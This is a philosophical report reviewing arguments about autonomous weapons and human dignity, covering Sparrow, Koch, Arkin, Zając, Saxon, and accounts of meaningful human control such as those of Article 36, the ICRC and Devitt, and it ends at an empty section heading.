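Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that autonomous weapons might reliably identify submarines, aircraft or tanks within a limited area, perhaps more reliably than people can. He expects them to do much worse against insurgents in a city. Since an objection based on inaccuracy would not rule out these weapons everywhere, he looks for a deeper one and finds it in "War and Massacre", a 1972 essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel.

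Nagel argued that the rules of war depend on how one person may treat another, and that the harm they prevent cannot fully explain them. In Nagel's view, whatever we do to someone intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject", and it should express an attitude to him "rather than just to the situation". That person should be able to recognise the attitude and see that he is its object. Sparrow calls this an interpersonal relationship, and holds that we must maintain it even with people we are trying to kill.

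The guard could do two things when the soldier attacks. If she shoots him, she responds to what he is doing, and he can understand why she fires at him. If she shoots his unarmed brother to make the soldier turn back, she responds only to the situation. The brother has done nothing that explains why she should aim at him, and she is using him to influence someone else.

Sparrow thinks that even applying the rules is a way of recognising someone as a person. Before firing, the guard asks whether the man is a civilian, who would have a right not to be attacked. By taking the question seriously, she acknowledges that he is the kind of being who can have such rights, even if she concludes that he is a soldier and she may shoot. This provides the explanation that Weizenbaum did not give. The standard it sets is fairly modest, because the guard need not know the man's name or feel sorry for him.

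This relationship seems to be missing when the autonomous gun makes the decision. The gun may check for the same signs as the guard, such as a uniform and a rifle, and reach the same result. But nobody has considered whether the man might have a right to be left alone, and in a sense nobody has decided that he should die. Sparrow finds this profoundly disrespectful and believes the intuition is central to the public's unease about killer robots.

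### Whether the robot is the killer or a tool

Sparrow then raises a problem for his own argument. The argument assumes that the robot does the killing, which is questionable unless the robot is a moral agent. We could equally well regard the robot as a tool that an officer uses to kill people. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer and the people killed.

An officer who deploys an autonomous robot does not know whom it will kill. But an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away is unlikely to know either, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If people can maintain the right relationship with their enemies while using these weapons, Sparrow sees no obvious reason why they could not do so while using a robot. This is known as the parity objection. Sparrow notes, however, that the comparison might instead make us more uneasy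 about missiles and mines.

He has a partial reply. Advocates of autonomous weapons praise them for making complex decisions without human help, and the more a weapon does this, the harder it is to see it as simply carrying out the officer's intention. Suppose the gun at the fence has learned in training to associate a certain way of walking with an attack, and fires at the soldier because he walks that way. The officer never thought about how people walk, so it is hard to say that he acknowledged anything about this man.

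However, Sparrow does not rest his case on this reply. He suspects that it depends on a richer idea of autonomy than he has assumed, and he expects that some autonomous weapons will have no agency and will carry out an officer's intentions as other weapons do.

More accurate sensors make no difference to this form of the argument. Giving the machine more independence strengthens it, because the officer's intention then has less to do with who dies. But if a machine became a full moral agent, it might be able to stand in the required relationship itself, in which case the objection would no longer apply.

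### Disrespect that depends on convention

Sparrow argues that even if the robot is only a tool, the officer may show disrespect by choosing it. Mutilating an enemy's corpse, for example, is a war crime. It causes the dead man no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention and may change, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is much more stable.

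The German philosopher Bernhard Koch (2024), in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, gives another example. Cutting off someone's hair is not usually degrading, but it was a terrible humiliation for the women who had their heads shaved in France just after the Second World War. Their humiliation was real, even though the meaning of the act came from a convention.

Sparrow believes a convention against sending robots to kill people already exists. He cites a survey of Americans that found high levels of hostility to the idea, which he interprets as a feeling that killing someone by robot treats them like vermin. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, put American opposition at 55 per cent, and German opposition to handing control of weapons to artificial intelligence at 71 per cent.

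These figures are weak evidence of a convention about respect. Only a slim majority opposes the weapons, whereas almost everyone is horrified by the mutilation of corpses. People may also oppose the weapons for other reasons, for example because they expect robots to kill civilians by mistake. To test Sparrow's interpretation, researchers would have to ask people whether they would still object if the robot made no mistakes.

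Defenders of autonomous weapons say that it cannot matter to the victim whether a missile comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter, since he dies in the same way. Sparrow persuasively replies that if the robot is the officer's tool, then the officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile it carries. Someone can therefore reasonably object to the robot while accepting the missile.

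Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case against these weapons much weaker than their critics might like. He still thinks the case is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them as "evil in themselves". He points out that people once thought chemical weapons were legitimate and changed their minds only after a long moral argument.

In a footnote, he adds that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to killer robots, as they got used to artillery and submarines, and then the conventions will change and the argument will eventually lapse. Even under a ban, familiarity with robots in civilian life might change the conventions, though he suspects that outrage at robots killing people would grow instead. This form of the argument could therefore fail if public feeling changed, and improvements in the machines would matter only if they changed that feeling.

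This argument centres on combatants, because the victim is an enemy whose humanity the officer insults. But whether the soldier at the fence has been insulted depends on what other people think of robots, and Sparrow does not say whose opinion counts if the two armies come from societies that think differently. If a general could truthfully say that nobody in his country regards death by robot as degrading, Sparrow would need to explain why the dead man's countrymen are entitled to disagree.

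### Awareness of killing a human being

Koch looks for a basis for this view in what human beings are. He does not object to robots that act on our bodies, and suggests that we would let one remove an appendix if it got better results than a surgeon. But an operation is meant to benefit the patient, while killing is final and does not serve the person killed. Koch argues that even then we owe the person a minimum of recognition, which is that whoever kills him should be aware of killing a human being.

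Koch defines a human being as someone who is conscious of himself and of a world around him. A machine without consciousness cannot be aware that it is destroying such a being. Koch says that for the machine, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. He thinks the violation of dignity lies in using a technology that bypasses recognition, though he does not think our dignity depends on whether others recognise it.

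This duty applies to soldiers as much as to civilians. A better image classifier would not fulfil it, though a conscious machine might. It requires much less than recognition as this report defines it, because a sadist who enjoys killing people is fully aware that they are people. Koch also has to explain why it is not enough that the officer who switched on the gun knew it would kill human beings.

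Koch himself says that the argument probably has a weak basis, because it relies on a moral intuition that not everyone shares. He also suggests that a machine that killed at once might violate soldiers' dignity less than imprecise weapons, which have left many to die slowly and without care. He regards such deaths as degrading.

His second argument is that if we hand decisions about killing to algorithms, we risk acting without dignity ourselves. *Crimes of Dispassion* similarly argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise those who use them as well as those they kill, and that authorisation and routine make this worse. A guard who switches on the gun every evening and goes to dinner may stop thinking about the people who approach the fence. This could be a good reason for her not to use the gun even if using it did not wrong the dead soldier. Reliable machines might add to the problem, because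 she would have fewer occasions to think about what they do.

The Holy See opposes autonomous weapons because machines cannot exercise moral judgement. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis wrote that such weapons can never be morally responsible, since the human capacity for moral judgement is more than a collection of algorithms. That June he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He made no exception for soldiers or for very capable machines. As Koch observes, Christians may base human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image, but many who accept human dignity do not share this belief and would need another reason to agree with the Pope.

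### Dignity in the treaty talks

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners for a ban have mainly argued that the weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. A similar argument helped bring about treaties against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Rosert and Sauer share the worry about civilians but think campaigners should put human dignity first.

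Their tactical reason is that the campaigners' main argument will lose its force if engineers make the weapons better at identifying civilians. States might also respond to that argument by only restricting the weapons, for example by allowing them on the high seas, where there are few civilians. The other reason is moral, because an argument about protecting civilians implies that killing soldiers with these machines is acceptable, and soldiers have dignity too. Yet when a group of government experts published ten possible guiding principles in August 2018, none mentioned dignity.

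They argue that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim, whether combatant or civilian, to a data point processed by a machine that has no conception of what taking a life means. They answer the objection that the victim is dead whatever killed him by saying that being recognised as human matters to the dying person, and even more to the society that kills him. They fear that a society may lose touch with its humanitarian norms when no soldier has the death on his conscience.

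Opponents complain that dignity has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer reply that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are also vague, and that the law of war relies on all of them. So a vague idea can be useful in law, but diplomats still have to know which weapons a rule about dignity would forbid, and they can't work that out from the phrase "data point". Koch warns that anyone who objects to reducing people to data points will hear that other military systems do the same.

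Koch would therefore have the campaign give weight to other arguments, especially the security risks, and Sharkey (2018) also advises against relying on dignity alone. Rosert and Sauer are willing to use any valid argument, so the dispute is largely about which should come first. If the objection were only to inaccuracy, the army could use the gun at the fence once the gun could reliably tell a rifle from a pipe. The dignity argument would still rule the gun out, but its supporters would have to persuade governments that their existing systems do not treat people as the gun does, or that those systems are wrong too. Koch doubts that armies which have used such systems successfully will accept that the systems are immoral.

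## The view that respect depends on how people are treated

On this view, an army should be judged by whom it attacks, how carefully it spares everyone else, and whether it has a good enough reason to use force. If it meets these standards, it wrongs nobody by letting a machine make the final selection of targets. A labourer who walks past a guarded fence with a pipe that could be mistaken for a weapon has good reason to prefer whichever is less likely to shoot him, a human guard or an automated gun. Critics who appeal to dignity would forbid the gun even if it made fewer mistakes than the guard.

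### Arkin on soldiers and machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in an influential paper, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), that such machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, mainly because they do not need to protect themselves. A guard who can't tell whether someone is holding a rifle or a pipe may shoot because she could die if she waits. A robot can wait to find out, because if the object is a rifle, the army loses only a machine.

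Engineers can also build a robot without fear or anger. Arkin thought it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He thought this probably contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expected robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster, and he suggested a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes. Surveys of soldiers in Iraq had helped convince him that armies can't rely on people under fire to obey the law.

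All this was a prediction, and Arkin listed "daunting problems" remaining, including how to turn the laws of war into rules a computer can apply and how to tell combatants from civilians. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he reported that his laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he supported Heyns's call for a moratorium. He later proposed using the weapons only in high-intensity wars between states and on specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter. But he thought that if robots ever did better than soldiers, there might be a "moral imperative" to use them, and he compared this with Human Rights Watch's position on using precision-guided weapons in cities.

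Arkin's point about self-protection supports robots in general more than autonomous ones. If the guard controls the gun from a bunker, she can wait just as safely. Any argument for removing her from the decision has to rely on her other weaknesses, such as anger, slowness and a tendency to see what she expects. Arkin did point out that remotely controlled drones have been open to abuse even with a human directly in charge.

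### The parity objection

Even if Arkin is right and the gun makes very few mistakes, a critic can still say that it killed an enemy soldier without recognising him as a person. The parity objection, which Sparrow raised against his own argument, is that the same is true of weapons armies already use.

1. An autonomous weapon cannot recognise the person it kills as a person.
2. A shell, a mine or a cruise missile cannot do so either, and the people who use these weapons often do not know whom they will kill.
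3. If the lack of recognition makes killing with an autonomous weapon a violation of dignity, it makes killing with the older weapons a violation too.
4. So either the older weapons also violate dignity, or the lack of recognition is not what is wrong with autonomous weapons.

In *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* (2016), Adam Saxton, then a researcher at an American think tank, asks whether the infantrymen killed by machine guns in the mud of the First World War died with substantially more dignity than soldiers who might be killed by autonomous machine guns in future.

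The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves used the objection against Sparrow, who had argued that we must maintain a relationship of respect even with enemies we are trying to kill. In *A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), they call his distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory" and conclude that it cannot support a moral difference between them. They accept that public aversion to a weapon counts against adopting it. But they think ethicists should not let public opinion decide the matter, because only some of the many things that influence it are good guides to what is right.

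A year earlier, Jenkins, Purves and Bradley Strawser had argued that artificial intelligence cannot act for the right reasons, and that this counts against using it to kill, though other considerations may outweigh this objection.

The parity objection does not prove that autonomous weapons are acceptable. Someone who is sure that killing requires recognition can accept the first alternative in step 4 and condemn artillery as well. But most critics of autonomous weapons are not pacifists, and few want to ban every weapon that kills at a distance, so they need to show how autonomous weapons differ from older ones.

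### Whether a human being chose the target

A shell or missile differs from an autonomous weapon in that a human being chose its target. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a barracks may not know who is inside, but he has decided that the people there are soldiers and that he may attack them. With an autonomous weapon, the machine itself selects a particular man as a target.

This answer works well for the barracks, but not for landmines. A soldier who lays a mine chooses a patch of ground and makes no judgement about the person who later steps on it. He may be asleep or dead by then. A critic could reply that a mine is itself a crude autonomous weapon and that many states have banned anti-personnel mines. But those states acted mainly to protect civilians, and to be consistent, the critic would also have to say that an anti-tank mine violates the dignity of the tank's crew.

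Area bombardment raises a different difficulty, because someone does choose the target, but chooses a district rather than particular people. Frances FitzGerald's history of the Vietnam War, quoted in Dan Saxon's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), describes bombs "released by an invisible pilot with incomprehensible intentions". The pilot knew where the bombs would fall, but the villagers could hardly have felt that he was responding to anything about them.

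If a human being only has to choose the place and time, an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon in a particular valley for one hour has done enough. Even an artillery officer would fail a stricter requirement that a human being consider each person who will die.

Suppose an officer is about to shell a field full of enemy soldiers, and engineers fit each shell with a sensor that diverts it from anyone who is unarmed. The machine now helps select who dies, yet it would be strange to say that this wrongs the soldiers who are still killed. A critic can answer that the officer had already judged the people in the field to be legitimate targets, and the sensor only spares some of them. In other cases, an army might send a weapon into a town where nobody has judged who is a legitimate target, because it wants the machine to make that judgement.

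That seems to be the best version of the answer. It requires somebody to have judged, on recent information, that the people in a particular place may be attacked. This would rule out leaving a mine in the ground for years or sending an autonomous weapon to search a city for targets, but it would allow an officer to fire an autonomous weapon at a trench he has just observed. So it separates careful from careless uses of both old and new weapons, and does not support a ban on autonomous weapons alone.

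In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022), the philosopher Leonard Kahn says that anyone who wants to prohibit autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity must identify a property that all of them have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Kahn observes that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on one. He does not prove that no such property exists, and a ban might be justified without one. Governments could forbid autonomous weapons but tolerate other weapons with the same fault, perhaps because autonomous weapons would make it much more widespread.

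Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, accepts much of this. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), she concludes that these weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. Because of this, and because she thinks the idea of dignity is ambiguous, she advises campaigners to also argue that the machines may be unable to obey the law of war, and that they could make war more likely or the world less stable. These objections don't apply in the same way to a shell fired by a gun crew, so pointing out that other weapons also offend against dignity does not answer them.

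### Birnbacher on the inflation of "dignity"

Philosophers who doubt the dignity argument also object to how its supporters use the word "dignity". The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who takes human dignity to be the inherent worth of every human being, complains in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016) that people inflate the idea. According to the Polish philosopher Maciej Zając's summary in *No Right To Mercy* (2020), Birnbacher objects to people applying the word to things other than individual human beings, using it for any immoral act rather than only for very serious violations of basic rights, and using it to express disgust and end the conversation.

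Birnbacher thinks that if we have already judged an act to be wrong, we add nothing substantial by saying that it violates dignity, although we seem to have given a reason. On this view, someone who objects to the gun at the fence should be able to name the right it violates. Zając even calls it nonsensical for a person to say that his dignity was violated but none of his rights were.

This demand is useful, but some critics can meet it. Asaro, for example, says the gun violates the soldier's right to life because no responsible person decided to kill him. Birnbacher would have to show that there is no such right, not just that the word "dignity" adds nothing to it.

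Birnbacher also considered only the dignity of civilians, on the grounds that soldiers are "part of the game". Zając, who shares his permissive conclusion, rejects this restriction. An army can wrong enemy soldiers by killing them treacherously, by making them suffer unnecessarily, or by killing them when their deaths would serve no military purpose. So we have to ask whether an army also wrongs them by killing them with an autonomous weapon.

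### Zając on mercy

In Zając's view, enemy soldiers have a right to be treated in a certain way, but not to be thought of in a certain way. The law of war already sets out how they must be treated. An army must not kill soldiers needlessly or cruelly, and must stop attacking them once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

Zając gives the example of a sniper who shoots a war criminal to stop him from hurting a civilian. The sniper may act from mercy or from cruelty, but the shot and its result are the same. A cruel motive reflects badly on the sniper, but Zając doesn't think it makes the shot impermissible. He adds that if armies allowed only soldiers with noble motives to fight, they would have to send most of their troops home.

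The ethicist Deane-Peter Baker points out a practical difficulty for anyone who thinks the process matters in itself. In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, he expects armies to prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous operation and remote control. If such a weapon killed someone, only its operators might know whether they had violated that person's dignity. Baker accepts that a hidden violation is still a violation, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. But he thinks such violations are an awkward basis for the laws of war, which mostly aim to reduce physical harm.

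Critics can reply that recognition need not be a noble feeling, and that even a fairly unpleasant guard could recognise the man as a person. Zając answers that only the people who write the rules, not those who obey them, need to appreciate the value of human life.

Zając takes Heyns's worry about mercy more seriously, and calls it the only dignity argument that is valid and does not reduce to another kind of argument. By mercy he means sparing an enemy whom one may lawfully kill. His main example is Ulysses Grant, the Union general in the American Civil War, who saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge and could not bring himself to turn his artillery on them. Over the next week Grant's men had to fight those troops again, and Grant worried that the Confederates would get away and become guerrillas. Zając concludes that mercy to an enemy usually puts somebody else at risk. Low-ranking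 soldiers know too little to judge that risk and have no authority to impose it on their comrades, so the enemy cannot have a right to their mercy.

This argument loses some of its force when robots do the fighting, because sparing an enemy need not endanger a nearby soldier. Zając sees this as an advantage of the machines, since an army could order them to take risks to capture people. But whether the terrified boy at the fence was spared would then depend on whether somebody had planned for cases like his.

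Child soldiers are the hardest case for Zając. He recalls an American unit in Afghanistan that refused even to consider killing a small child whom the Taliban were using as a lookout. He suggests giving the machines different rules where they are likely to meet children, and sending soldiers with the machines who can switch off the autonomous mode. The second suggestion partly concedes the critics' point, because it relies on a human to notice cases the rules don't cover.

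Zając also predicts that armies will stop sending conscripts and children to fight once machines make it futile, much as they gave up cavalry charges after the invention of the machine gun. Saxton's example of the infantrymen gives reason to doubt this, since generals kept sending men against machine guns for years.

### Saxon on the people who delegate

Saxon, a lawyer, agrees that an otherwise lawful killing by a machine does not violate the dead person's dignity. What matters, he writes, is "how we are treated and why, not who or what is treating us". The law of war has never required soldiers to tell an enemy why they are killing him, and civilians who die in a lawful attack on a military target seldom learn the reason for it.

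He also relies on court decisions that separate killing from degrading treatment. In 2001 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an "outrage upon personal dignity", a war crime that covers serious humiliation. The European Court of Human Rights likewise considers the right to life separately from the right not to suffer degrading treatment.

These decisions are limited evidence about the moral question because the courts were deciding which offence an act fell under. A murder can be a terrible wrong to the victim without counting as humiliation. The law also varies. Saxon notes that in Germany, when the state violates the right to life, it also offends against human dignity.

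He nevertheless opposes handing most decisions to kill to machines, because of how this affects the living. He thinks people need to reason about important decisions in order to live with dignity, and that they develop good judgement by making such decisions and reflecting on them. Autonomous weapons will fight too fast for anyone to follow their reasoning or step in when it goes wrong. Officers will then lose the opportunity to think about killing and, over time, the ability to reason well about it.

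Saxon distinguishes this from using an autopilot, which follows mechanical rules about matters such as altitude, because decisions to kill involve principles that can conflict. He accepts that keeping people in charge may sometimes lead to more deaths, and agrees with Heyns that dignity must in some cases override even the right to life. He allows exceptions in extraordinary circumstances.

It is hard to tell a soldier that he must face a greater risk of death so that his commander can exercise her judgement. Saxon's argument is more persuasive if her judgement also protects other people, but then it depends partly on results. The argument is also mainly about speed. If the gun at the fence took four minutes to decide and displayed its reasons throughout, the guard could follow its reasoning and stop it, and she would lose less of what Saxon wants to protect. Saxton, who rejects a ban, also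 sees the main threat to dignity in the relation between weapons and their operators. He fears that soldiers may feel less responsible for the destruction they cause.

### Five civilian deaths or ten

Suppose soldiers kill 10 civilians in every 100 strikes, and an autonomous weapon kills 5 in every 100 strikes on similar targets. Over 1,000 strikes, an army that used the weapon instead of soldiers would kill 50 civilians rather than 100.

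Arkin would conclude from these figures that there may be a moral imperative to use the machine. Jenkins and Purves suggest that an army is obliged to use autonomous weapons if it would be permitted to send soldiers but expects the weapons to kill fewer civilians. Zając would permit the weapons, and thinks that a ban meant to protect dignity would probably damage it.

Kahn reaches a similar conclusion while granting that killing enemy soldiers by machine might express contempt for them. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position to stop large-scale assaults on civilians. She could send well-disciplined troops, or a machine that is even better at telling civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks that dignity itself requires her to send the machine, unless something else counts against it. He considers damaging people's basic ability to direct their own lives a more serious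 violation than expressing contempt for them, and he thinks that failing to protect civilians is a violation of the more serious kind. He was writing about future machines, and in July 2022 he thought that autonomous weapons would consistently do better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers in few if any situations.

On the other side, Saxon would normally keep the decision with people despite the extra deaths. Asaro and Heyns would say a machine still should not decide to kill anyone. Rosert and Sauer object that sparing civilians does not make it acceptable to attack combatants with these weapons. Sharkey would also ask how the weapons affect the likelihood of war.

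Even someone who cares only about how people are treated needs more than these figures. They are deaths per strike, and an army that risks no soldiers may strike more often. At 2,000 strikes the machine would kill 100 civilians, as many as the soldiers did in 1,000, and at 3,000 it would kill 150. The figures also compare only two arrangements. If a guard with the machine's advice killed 4 civilians per 100 strikes, fewer than the machine's 5, saving civilians would not be a reason to remove her.

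Casualty totals also don't show who dies. If soldiers would have killed ten civilians and a machine kills five, three of those five might be people the soldiers would not have killed. Those three could fairly ask what justified exposing them to the machine. It also matters whether the civilians died as an unintended effect of attacks on military targets or because the weapon aimed at them. Zając accepts that the law should forbid a weapon capable of rare but extraordinarily harmful acts, even if it caused fewer violations overall.

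Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the weapons by appealing to what they call the "non-aggregative structure of right" in just war theory. On this kind of approach, we cannot justify killing one person just because more people will survive.

Better data could answer some of these questions, such as how often the army strikes and whom it hits. But a count of civilian deaths cannot show whether the enemy soldier at the fence had a right to a human decision. If he did, those who defend that right still have to say how many civilian deaths an army should accept to honour it. In this example, honouring it would mean 50 more civilian deaths over 1,000 strikes.

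## The view that people can respect others through machines they control

Someone who wants to save those 50 civilians may deny that doing so would deprive the enemy soldier of a human decision. A person who writes a letter of condolence conveys her sympathy to the family through it, even though the letter itself feels nothing. On this view, people can use a weapon in a similar way. The gun at the fence need not recognise the man as a person if firing or holding fire is still the act of people who do.

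Supporters of this view have to explain when a machine's action still counts as a person's act. The usual answer is that the machine must be under meaningful human control. Switching it on can't be enough, since somebody does that with every autonomous weapon.

### A campaign group's demand

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a government minister's promise that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The group welcomed the promise but thought it could mean almost nothing. A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had argued that an unmanned aircraft could legally fire on the basis of its own sensors, provided its control system properly applied the law of war. Every weapon is also under human control in a weak sense, because somebody always sets some limits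 on its mission.

Article 36 therefore asked that the people planning and carrying out an attack know about the target area, what the weapon will do there, and why the system proposed a particular target. It also asked that a human operator take a positive step to start the attack, and that those who assessed the information and carried out the attack answer for the result. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer signals to do so.

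The group wanted control over individual attacks. It accepted that one attack might have several targets, but thought that people lose meaningful control if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh consideration. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which left it unclear what they wanted humans to control. The omission could matter because an officer who can switch the gun off at any time controls the gun, but it may still fire at the man at the fence without anyone having considered whether it should.

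In a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that this vagueness helps diplomats keep talking, but they also think somebody has to say what makes control meaningful.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps her from going outside to help a stranger fails the first condition, and someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act, and they set two corresponding conditions for controlling it.

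One condition, which they call tracking, is that a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If an officer uses a system to find out whether there are children at a target, the system tracks this fact if it would report children when they are there and not when they aren't. It must also act on the officer's reasons, so that it would hold fire because the figures are children but might not if they were young men carrying explosives.

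Good results do not prove that a system is tracking, because tracking depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because it had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Similarly, the gun at the fence might have learned from recordings in which attackers came at dusk and labourers at midday. It could pass its tests and still shoot a labourer because he was walking home at dusk.

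The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helped design or use the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. She need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he hits someone, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink.

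Suppose the engineers know that the gun is unreliable at dusk but assume that any problem will be the officer's responsibility. The officer accepts responsibility for the gun but believes that it can recognise a rifle in any light. Tracing requires someone who both understands the gun's limits and accepts responsibility for it, and nobody here does both. On this theory, the gun is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intended to misuse it and its makers understood its limits.

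This theory does not require anyone to approve each attack. Asaro and others hold that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can control something from a distance in time as well as space. The reasons a system tracks may even be those of its designers or legislators. Still, in 2018 they thought critics were right about the robots of the time, which could not respond to everything that matters morally on a battlefield. They also doubted that commanders who followed existing military procedures would understand such weapons well enough, or feel responsible for them. They left open the possibility that better machines, training and institutions could solve these problems.

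People can also meet the tracking condition by changing the machine's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. An army could likewise build an outer fence with warning signs to keep labourers from wandering into the area the gun covers.

Even complete control does not guarantee respect. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the aim of meaningful human control as avoiding situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can meet both conditions for such control and still do wrong. Their example is a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. Similarly, an officer who regarded everyone beyond the fence as vermin could have excellent control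 over a gun. So anyone who says that we can respect people through machines must show both that the machine's act is ours and that we gave proper weight to the fact that those affected are persons.

### The Red Cross on intention

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) bases its ethical case for human control on agency, dignity and responsibility. The ICRC concluded that what the weapon does in a specific attack must be connected closely enough to what the user intends.

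With an ordinary weapon, a soldier might decide to attack a particular armoured vehicle at a particular place and time. The user of an autonomous weapon instead gives it a target description, called a signature, and sets an area and a time period. She has decided to attack whatever armoured vehicles match the signature within those limits. The ICRC suggests that she is therefore not applying her intention to each attack.

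The difference matters more when the target is a person. Like Heyns, the ICRC points out that a human guard could spare an enemy soldier even when the law allows her to shoot him. If an autonomous gun killed him, the cause would be that he matched the gun's target signature, but perhaps nobody could give a reason that justified killing him in those circumstances. Even a highly reliable weapon could have this fault, so the ICRC does not think reliability settles the ethical question.

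The ICRC treats the connection as a matter of degree. A weapon that operates for ten minutes over one field leaves less to chance than one that operates for a week over a province. People can also limit the kinds of target a weapon may attack, supervise it, and keep the power to switch it off. But the ICRC thought the ethical concerns, taken together, might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people, and it has since called for a ban on them.

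### Advance control directives

Some machines act too fast for a person to supervise, such as a system that shoots at incoming missiles. Others act so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention, such as a robot submarine on a long patrol. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders do their thinking beforehand and write it down in an "advance control directive".

Before a mission, the commander would work through it in simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulations would slow down fast encounters and speed up slow ones so that people could think about each decision. The commander would then sign a directive setting out what the weapon may and may not do, its abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it is suited to, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. While out of contact, the weapon would act within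 these limits and keep a record for later review.

A directive for the gun at the fence might let it fire only at someone who aims a rifle at the guard post and ignores a spoken warning. It might also forbid firing at anyone with raised hands and require the gun to alert the guard if the figure could be a child. Devitt claims only that a weapon of this kind should have a directive if it is justified, not that any particular one is acceptable.

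Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. She admits there is plenty of evidence that these documents often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and it is hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth. She thinks military directives might work better for a limited set of functions, because a machine will not depart from what the commander authorised.

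That reliability is also a danger, because a gun that cannot depart from its directive will follow it even when it does not fit the circumstances. A relative or doctor at the bedside, by contrast, can notice that a patient's directive does not suit what has happened.

The medical comparison has another weakness. Devitt considers the objection that a commander, unlike a patient, is not deciding about her own body, and replies that the commander still risks moral and legal responsibility. That risk gives the commander reason to take the directive seriously. But a patient's directive gets much of its authority from expressing her own wishes about her own treatment, and the man at the fence had no say in the commander's directive. A closer comparison might be a hospital's rules for treating patients who have not yet arrived. Those patients did not write the rules, but the people who did may have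 thought carefully about what they would owe them.

### Three jobs for a human in the loop

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that we can work out much of what human control should involve from the objections to autonomous weapons. The main objections are that machines make mistakes, that there may be nobody responsible for what they do, and that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies. A human in the loop would therefore have three jobs: catching errors, bearing responsibility, and recognising the person affected. Someone who approves a strike does not necessarily do all three.

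A technician might check the gun's measurements and reject any object that is the wrong shape for a rifle. She believes she is testing a sensor, and nobody has told her that her answers decide whether the gun fires at people. She is good at catching errors and may save the labourer with the pipe, but she cannot recognise him as a person, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for a death.

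If a guard instead sees only a red square and must approve or refuse the shot, the army can hold her responsible because her name is in the log. But with no other view of the fence, she cannot tell whether the system is wrong, and she knows nothing about the man that could lead her to spare him.

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish a person's role responsibility (the duties she must answer for) from her causal responsibility (how much she affects the outcome). Their mathematical model estimates this effect on average over many possible events, and they found that it is often low even when the person has major functions in the system. The model is simplified and assumes full knowledge of how the person and the machine perform, but the result shows why giving someone a role does not guarantee her any real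 influence.

Suppose a young conscript watches the fence through a good camera and can refuse any shot. He sees that the enemy soldier is a terrified boy and refuses. The conscript has recognised the boy as a person, but he may be no better than the gun at telling a rifle from a pipe, and he may have too little training to answer for the gun's faults.

A measure of average influence could miss what the conscript did. If he approves 999 shots and refuses one, his average effect is small, but that refusal saves the boy's life. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would affect far more outcomes without recognising anyone as a person. Experiments and evidence from actual strikes are needed to establish how well real reviewers do any of these jobs.

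### Recognising people before they arrive

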